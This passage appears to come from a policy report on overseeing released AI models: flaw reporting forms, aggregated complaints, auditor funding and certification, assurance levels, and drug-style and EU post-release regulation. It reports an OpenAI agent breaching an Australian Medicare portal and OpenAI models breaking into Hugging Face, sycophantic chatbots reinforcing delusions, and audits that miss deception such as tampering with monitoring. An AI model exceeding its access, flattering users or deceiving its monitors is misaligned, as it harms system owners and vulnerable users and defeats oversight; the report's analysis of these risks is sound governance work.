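Carlini used to test ordinary software for a living, with set rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. At the workshop described by Stanford HAI, he said disclosure of AI flaws was much more ad hoc. A flaw in a model's API can affect the developer and every company that builds on it, and nobody had settled whom a researcher should notify. His team told the companies it knew to be vulnerable before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Such changes can also hinder reviewers if they restrict access to token probabilities.

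A standard form would make flaws easier to report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes one, which Longpre and Appel summarize in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A report would identify the system and when the flaw occurred, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is. If the flaw is a kind of answer the system gives, the report should also state how often the system gives it.

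The frequency matters because a developer that hears only that its chatbot encouraged self-harm may try the same prompt twice, get two safe replies and close the case. If the report includes the frequency, such as 14 of 200 attempts, the developer knows to try many more times and can also check whether a fix worked. If 200 attempts after the fix all produce safe replies, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the new failure rate, compared with the original 7%.

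Companies already pay "bug bounties" to people who report security faults. The 2025 proposal would extend these to "flaw bounties", which also reward reports about safety and trustworthiness. Such payments would help researchers without grants, but a company that pays for every report may receive many trivial ones. Paying only for flaws its staff can reproduce would reduce this problem, though it would disadvantage people reporting a harm that took months to develop.

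### Flaws that affect several developers

Programmers can usually trace an ordinary software bug to particular lines of code, change them and confirm that the bug is gone. A flaw in a model is often a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, with no single line to correct. The developer may also have changed the model before anyone tries to reproduce the flaw.

AI products also contain ordinary software, so this difference is easy to exaggerate. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, told the same workshop that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure programming practices.

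Flaws that transfer between models are harder to deal with. Similar models often have similar weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. An ordinary software bug can also affect many companies if they use the same component, but the component's maintainer can write one patch for all of them. Developers of separate models must each test their own model and find their own fix. If the first to finish announces what it repaired, attackers may learn how to exploit the other models.

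Longpre and Appel therefore recommend a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, such as developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. Researchers would no longer have to guess which companies are affected, but a center that stored reports of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for hackers.

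FLARE-AI, the flaw reporting system that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, does some of the center's work without storing reports. They first surveyed 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect those competitors.

A person reporting a flaw through the FLARE-AI form first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing such material may be a crime even for a researcher. The other two yes-or-no answers determine which fields appear next. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

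The software then suggests recipients based on the systems and kind of flaw the report describes. The reporter can send the report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, or download it and contact them privately. Recipients get the same information in a format their own software can read.

Forty-nine experts from 32 organizations commented on early versions of the form. Many fields are optional because reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail. Security researchers also used prototypes to report flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. These sessions show that people could use the form, but a company can still ignore even a perfect report, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

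### Learning from many weak complaints

Most users can't write a good flaw report. Someone may remember only that a chatbot made a relative's delusions worse over several weeks. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest combining such complaints. People affected by a particular system would report bad experiences, and an administrator would look for patterns over time and act on them.

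Two American reporting systems show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that resulted. Officials who run VAERS, the vaccine database, instead look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

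After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, social media informally combined users' complaints, because likes and reposts made it obvious that many people had noticed the same problem. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, but these posts did not get as quick a response. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because the posts read as separate personal stories, though delusions are also harder to fix than a bad update.

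In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out when a pattern in reports is evidence that a group faces a greater risk. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 30% of the people who report that it encouraged self-harm. Teenagers may suffer this harm more often, or they may just be more likely to report it.

Let β be a group's share of reports divided by its share of users. Let b be the number of reports per case of harm in that group, divided by the same ratio for all users. The group's risk relative to the average is then

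relative risk = β / b

If teenagers are at most 1.5 times as ready to report as the average user, their risk is at least 3 / 1.5, or twice the average. If they are three times as ready, the reports are no evidence of extra risk. An analyst can't work out b from the reports alone, and so must estimate it another way or try a range of plausible values. To calculate β, an outside reviewer would also need the ages of the chatbot's users, which usually only the developer has.

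Another statistical problem is that an analyst who runs an ordinary test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which require stronger evidence so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays low however often the analyst checks. They tried three such tests on real VAERS reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with that risk set at 10%. The tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and on how much over-representation it required. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021 and the latest on 20 April.

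This is impressive because researchers confirmed the pattern only in later studies. But the team already knew to look for heart inflammation, which doctors had begun to notice in early 2021. An unknown harm from a chatbot would be harder to find because the analyst would first have to recognize that differently worded complaints describe the same problem.

Selective reporting can also hide a harm completely. In the sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers more highly, so people misled by flattery have little reason to complain. A person with a delusion may be grateful to the chatbot that confirms it. Accepting reports from friends and relatives would help, as long as analysts remember that people who live alone may have nobody to report for them.

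Organized campaigns can create a false pattern. Suppose teenagers file 100 of 1,000 reports, matching their 10% share of users. If campaigners then submit 300 false reports in the names of teenagers, the teenage share rises to 31%, about as high as in the earlier example. An administrator could check a random sample of reports against the original conversations, but would need users' permission to read them.

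Choosing an administrator also involves a compromise. A developer can repair the model itself, but it may keep embarrassing patterns private. Outsiders can publish what they find, but many depend on temporary grants and close when the money runs out. Outsiders can still succeed without the company's cooperation. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collected pay data from rideshare drivers and influenced legislation.

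### When to publish

Publishing a flaw helps attackers most if the flaw is unfixed and the report explains how to exploit it. In ordinary software, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. The deadline pressures companies that would prefer to wait. Research cited in the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure made software companies release patches much sooner.

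A 90-day wait before publishing won't suit every flaw in AI. Developers may need longer to deal with a weakness that affects several companies' models. But if a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses of a medicine, earlier disclosure may be better, because users can protect themselves as soon as they know and the warning is of almost no use to attackers. For open-weight models, waiting gives hosting services time to add filters, but many copies will keep the flaw however long the researcher waits.

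Researchers can often publish a warning while withholding the dangerous details. Carlini's team left out one measurement of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request but published the method after the companies had responded. If a flaw could help someone build a biological weapon, the method itself may have to stay secret. Too much caution can also do harm. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers unsure of the rules sometimes shared findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public awareness.

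A safe harbor raises a similar worry, because an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court or independent reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who stole data or kept a flaw secret to exploit it would have no protection. HackerOne likewise excludes research done for extortion, and advises people to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed.

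This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but weaker for account bans, because a developer has only minutes to decide whether to stop someone who is asking how to make a pathogen. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and charities approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for how those researchers use their access. That makes sense for the most dangerous subjects but would be excessive for a journalist testing how a chatbot talks to lonely people. For most research, a quick appeal after a mistaken ban should be enough.

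These are all reasons to delay telling the public about a problem, but not to keep it from people who could fix it or may already have been harmed by it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

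Even if the agent did little damage, the delay left the government unable to respond for about three months. Officials who don't know about a breach have no reason to look for the weakness behind it, check whether anyone else has used it, or preserve the records that would show what happened. They also can't warn patients if the breach turns out to be worse than it first appeared. The delay damaged trust in OpenAI, and the government began planning tougher rules for AI.

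In a case like this, some of the delay may come from the developer not noticing the breach, and better monitoring could shorten it. Once a developer knows, it should privately tell the owner of the affected system within hours or days, even if it doesn't yet understand why the agent acted as it did. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to governments, but a developer can tell the owner without a law requiring it.

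## Choosing, paying and certifying reviewers

Reviewers with good access and legal protection still need money, and for some work someone has to choose the reviewer. Both the funding and the choice can bias the findings. A developer that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, and a reviewer that depends on a ministry for income may avoid subjects the minister dislikes.

### Who chooses and who pays

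A developer, a regulator or a neutral pool of qualified reviewers could decide who examines a model, or reviewers could choose for themselves what to examine, as university researchers usually do. The money could come from the developer, a levy on all large developers, the state or foundations. The table shows the bias that each combination invites, ways to limit it, and the cost. The entries are reasoned guesses, because nobody seems to have compared all 16 combinations.

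| Who chooses | Developer pays | Levy pays | State pays | Foundations pay | What limits the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Gentle findings, to win the next contract | Gentle findings, to be chosen again | Gentle findings, at public expense | Tact, to keep access | Long fixed terms; someone who rechecks the work |
| Regulator | Findings the regulator wants; needlessly expensive reviews | Findings the regulator wants | Ministers' priorities | Subjects that suit both regulator and funder | Published criteria; appeals |
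| Neutral pool | Leniency toward a reviewer's biggest clients | Opinions common in the pool | Caution before budget decisions | Funders' favorite subjects | Random assignment; wide membership |
| Reviewer | Subjects the developer likes | Subjects liked by whoever distributes the levy | Subjects in favor with the government | Alarming findings that attract grants | Several funders; methods fixed in advance |
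| **Cost** | The reviewer's fee, with little administration | Fees, plus a body to collect and distribute them | Taxes, which compete with other spending | Nothing for the public, but grants are small and temporary | |

Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Economists led by Esther Duflo randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Emissions readings are also easier to check than a judgment about whether a chatbot made someone ill.

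Illinois has nevertheless chosen the combination in the table's top left cell for the annual audits it will require from January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. These protections are useful, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

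Making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove that reason either, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out. Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there are few such developers. The proposal called for progress toward other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but under its September 2026 arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic still paid its evaluator.

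A levy would break this link if developers also lost the power to choose their reviewers. It would also be a form of pooled funding, which Anthropic favors. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $500,000 a year from a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, and far more from larger companies.

### What evaluation costs

U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's research on AI. That amount is a maximum, since the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ is "up to $10,000,000". Some reports give $15 million a year, which is higher than the documented figure. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft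 federal bill from June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for three years, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports, but Congress has not passed it.

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Short audit of one system | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Audit lasting several months | $1 million or more |
| Continuous audit of a whole company | Several million dollars a year |
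| Replaying DelusionEval with long transcripts | About $825, before salaries |

The three audit prices are loose estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing*. If they are right, CAISI's whole budget would pay for between 16 and 33 short audits. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer at the Illinois threshold, so large developers can easily afford one. Testing a public product can be much cheaper, according to the estimate in the last row, which is based on the token prices used earlier. A small charity could afford that test but none of the audits.

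### Assurance levels

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both end with a report of no serious problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence each kind of audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it may miss | Rules for auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between a company's documents and its practice | Disclose conflicts of interest |
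| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy work and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Accreditation, several clients, and a gap between working for the company and auditing it |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Payment from someone other than the developer |
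| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as the best existing practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. METR's later access to Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, though METR is not accredited because no accreditation program exists yet.

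The levels would stop a developer from presenting a quick test as a thorough inspection. They are less useful for judging research on users. Under the proposal, audits would cover addiction and self-harm, but the levels depend mainly on how much an auditor can see inside the company. A clinical trial that used only the public product would rank below AAL-1, however good its evidence about users. A separate rating for such studies could depend on their sample, comparison group and measures of harm.

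### Independent verification organizations

Several states have been working out who counts as a qualified assessor. According to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), Virginia enacted a framework in April 2026 for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. California followed in September with SB 813.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, and can lose its status for misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity or other failings.

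No company has to hire an IVO, but early drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong reason to. At first, certification was a defense against liability if a model injured someone. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Either version would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. In the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. This protects victims better but leaves IVOs unsure of finding customers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told CIO Dive that she saw the new laws as a first step toward more required or expected audits.

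A companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may perform these audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from checking their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will lead to a job offer.

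The draft federal bill would go further. CAISI would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

### Accrediting people and firms

Certification usually recognizes a person's competence, while accreditation applies to an organization. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, draws on interviews with 15 people who had experience of AI assessment, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about who should accredit assessors, and some thought that standards limit what an assessor looks for.

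Fifteen interviews can't show how well certification works, and some of the interviewees may benefit if it becomes common. The list of three skills may also be too narrow, since a psychiatrist studying delusions might have none of them. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialties, which would help if the tracks included medicine and education. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes specialty endorsements, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

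### Two precedents

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75.

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

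Enforcement was also weak. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Better-qualified auditors would not have fixed this, because most of the employers had no published audit. The frontier laws define more clearly who is covered, using computation and revenue. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that audits in Illinois check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer there largely writes its own test. California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but routine inspections would be more reliable than depending on complaints.

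The energy company Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was famous and had licensed accountants, years of inside access and staff based permanently at Enron's headquarters. It still approved accounts that hid debts and exaggerated profits, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. When one of Andersen's senior accountants objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the work.

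Enron shows the risk of using embedded evaluators and of AAL-2, which combines deep access with payment by the developer. AAL-3 handles this risk better because it requires funding from another source. But nobody yet knows how to run an AAL-3 audit for AI, so outside funding shouldn't have to wait until the technical methods are ready.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The act also gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of choosing the auditor, though each company still pays its own auditor. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by a levy on public companies, to inspect auditors' work.

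The reforms made auditing easier to check but not reliably good. In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in nearly half of the audits examined. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, licensed firms were doing poor work that only inspection uncovered. A similar body to inspect AI reviewers' work would be more valuable than certification alone.

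### Whom certification could exclude

Certification can improve quality by keeping out incompetent firms and giving customers a way to complain. Industry groups objected to AB 1405 partly because they thought AI auditing barely existed and lacked standards for methods or conduct. As opponents of the bill, they had a motive to stress these gaps, but there are in fact no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier models.

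The same requirements can keep out small groups. California's auditors must keep records for ten years, supply written procedures and pay an annual fee that may be set high enough to cover the register's running costs. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of those costs, for an earlier version of the bill, as $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000, which an accounting firm could afford but a support group for people harmed by chatbots could not. Licensed accountants also meet several of the law's requirements by following their own profession's rules, so they can enter the market more easily than other specialists.

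Certification is also a problem for critical groups, because certifiers look for objectivity and people who believe a product hurt them have an interest in the result. Yet those people may know best what to look for.

Most public testing should fall outside the register. AB 1405 defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, and it covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law. A university that measures a chatbot's answers for its own research is not working for a third party or auditing those controls. But a charity might have to register if a parents' association asks it to check whether a companion chatbot has the suicide protocol that California law requires. The agency can write regulations, and it would be sensible to exempt unpaid work that relies only on public products and documents.

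### Open testing and vetted access

A two-tier system could preserve most of the benefits of certification while excluding fewer people. No government has adopted the version described here.

In the open tier, anyone could test a public product, collect donated conversations and publish the results without a certificate. Reviewers would disclose their funding and methods, and readers would judge the work. The vetted tier would cover access to private conversations, model internals and models without safeguards. An independent body would check that a team had the right skills and security for its particular project.

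Small groups could also join vetted projects. *Frontier AI Auditing* already expects a lead auditor to bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, so a university could work with a patients' group in the same way. A levy could pay for both tiers. Most of it would fund vetted reviews by teams drawn at random from those qualified, and a fixed share would fund small grants for open testing. Neither developers nor ministers would choose the grant recipients.

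Companies might dismiss findings from the open tier because the reviewers lack a certificate. This is a serious objection, since companies already respond publicly to few findings even from well-known evaluators. One partial solution is to require certified auditors to read outside studies of the models they audit and say in their reports whether they agree.

Some people would also publish bad or partisan tests, as they can now. A licensing system that stopped them would stop good critics too, and in the United States it would probably violate the First Amendment. Certificates would help readers by showing which reviewers have had their competence checked.

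The vetting body could become a way to exclude critics, especially if politicians appointed its members. Publishing its reasons and allowing appeals would help. Several vetting bodies would make it harder for any one to shut a critic out, but applicants could then go to the most careless one. That risk may be acceptable for studies of loneliness, but a single strict body seems safer for access to a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

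Random selection also works badly when only a few organizations are qualified. Many experts on frontier models own shares in a developer or used to work for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let recent employees handle narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and it would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Even with these rules, random selection from three or four organizations would keep assigning the same people to the same companies. Until more organizations qualify, the body running the pool may have to choose reviewers itself and explain each choice publicly.

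## Acting on what is found after release

A reviewer who finds a fault in a released model can publish the finding, but that doesn't fix the model. Casper and colleagues found no specific public response to 86% of the serious findings they examined. Whether anyone acts depends on which remedies are still available and who has a legal duty to use them.

### Possible responses

A developer can correct a model, tighten its safeguards, warn users, limit who may use it or withdraw it. Some of these options are no longer available once the model's weights are public or a newer model has replaced it.

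| Response | Model on the developer's servers | Open weights | Model already replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the model or its instructions | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who download the new version | Useful if the successor has the same fault |
| Tighten safeguards | Works, but blocks some harmless requests | Hosting companies can add filters; people with their own copies can remove them | Can go into the successor |
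| Warn users | Can appear in the product | Depends on people seeing the announcement | Helps people who are still acting on bad advice |
| Limit who may use it | Account or age checks | Works only on hosted services | Rarely matters |
| Withdraw it | Can take hours | Download sites can remove it, but copies remain | Matters only if other products still use the model |

OpenAI could easily withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had a better version to restore. Most faults are harder to deal with. A developer can add a warning with little effort, but someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to them is unlikely to take much notice. Withdrawing a model also takes away its good uses. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

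The best time to respond to a fault in an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) suggests holding back the weights at first and widening access as monitoring produces evidence. A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for six months, let outsiders study it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. If someone finds a fault after publication, other people may have to protect the potential victims, for example by patching the software that the model can attack.

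Findings about a replaced model can still be useful because its successor may have the same fault. GPT-5.4, for example, showed some of the delusional behavior that researchers had found in older chatbots. A reasonable rule would be to assume that a serious finding applies to the next model until the developer shows otherwise.

### How regulators handle medicines

Drug regulators routinely act on evidence that arrives after approval, because pre-approval trials are small. International guidelines for long-term medicines call for about 1,500 participants, 100 of whom take the drug for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular delayed side effect, it could still occur in up to 3% of patients, by the rule of three.

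Later evidence comes from reports of side effects, studies of health records and further trials. In the United States, doctors and patients can report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must pass on reports of serious, unexpected ones within 15 days.

The painkiller Vioxx shows why regulators need several sources of evidence. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older drug, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group. Individual reports couldn't either, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

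At that time the FDA could not order a new label and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The label changed in April 2002, 14 months after the agency's advisers discussed the trial. A clear answer came in September 2004 from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Of 1,287 people taking Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

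In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require manufacturers to study drugs already on sale and to order label changes. Before requiring a study, the agency must conclude that side-effect reports and existing health records would not answer the question. It can require a clinical trial only if a less burdensome study would not be enough. If the agency wants a label changed, the manufacturer has 30 days to propose the change or explain why it disagrees. The two sides normally have up to 30 more days to discuss it, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order.

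The same law required the FDA to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million patients. In the system, now called Sentinel, insurers and hospitals run the FDA's queries on their own records and send back totals. This is a precedent for running reviewers' queries on AI developers' chat logs.

The comparison between drugs and AI fails in several ways. A drug stays the same for years, so the results of a three-year trial still apply to the product on sale when the trial ends. A chatbot would probably have been replaced by several newer models in that time. However, a developer can fix a chatbot in a day, and no manufacturer can change a drug that quickly. Pharmacies keep records of who takes a drug, but only the developer knows how many people ask its chatbot about medicines. Doctors read drug labels for their patients, while chatbot users usually have nobody in that role.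 Attackers also look for new ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a drug's side effects don't change in response to what its label says.

The FDA is also in a stronger position than any AI regulator in the United States, because nobody may sell a new medicine without its approval. But a duty to reply doesn't require a licensing system. A law could give a developer 30 days, or fewer for an urgent fault, to fix a problem or explain publicly why it disagrees with the finding.

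### The European Union

The EU has given officials more power over released models than any American state has. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

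The strictest rules concern "systemic risk". The act defines this partly by a model's effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and partly by its link to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code of practice must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model creates others. A chatbot that worsens delusions in many people might qualify as a risk to public health, although its developer could reply that flattery doesn't require advanced capabilities.

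Signatories must monitor their models after release. The European Commission suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, reading public forums and supporting academic studies. Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to give this access if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions.

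The code also protects these evaluators. A developer that signs it may not sue them or close their accounts for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow conditions such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, and it needs permission to train its models on the evaluators' tests. These terms meet several of the demands that Longpre and colleagues made in 2024. However, the developer writes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. The access is also meant for studying systemic risks, so a psychologist interested in loneliness might not get it.

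**Serious incidents.** According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. The Dutch organization ALLAI (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough. The hypothetical overdose that falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident could therefore count as a serious incident in Europe.

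**Alerts from scientists.** The AI Act created a panel of independent scientists, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, requires the panel to have reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level and to explain the relevant facts. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel to agree. A university with an alarming result could take it to the panel. After an alert, the AI Office may use its powers but doesn't have to.

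**Evaluation and recall.** An alert can lead the AI Office to run its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation when a developer's documents don't show whether it has followed the rules. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way.

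The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. Asking for documents is a sensible start, but it reveals little about whether the office would order the withdrawal of a popular model from the market.

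The AI Office may not have enough people to evaluate many models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a Chinese news report, *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Real Enforcement*, Gao (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

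The EU has also postponed rules that would cover some ordinary harms. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that requirements for certain "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or grades students. Until the rules apply, someone who finds that such a system discriminates will have to rely mainly on older laws.

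### The American states and Congress

California's SB 53 covers fewer harms. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so 60 separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed would not count. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

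Under California's SB 53, anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't give outside reviewers access to models or usage data. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. The law doesn't authorize the state to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

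*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and government bodies check what they say. The report adds that California still needs stronger evaluation organizations and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but may also want the law to look successful.

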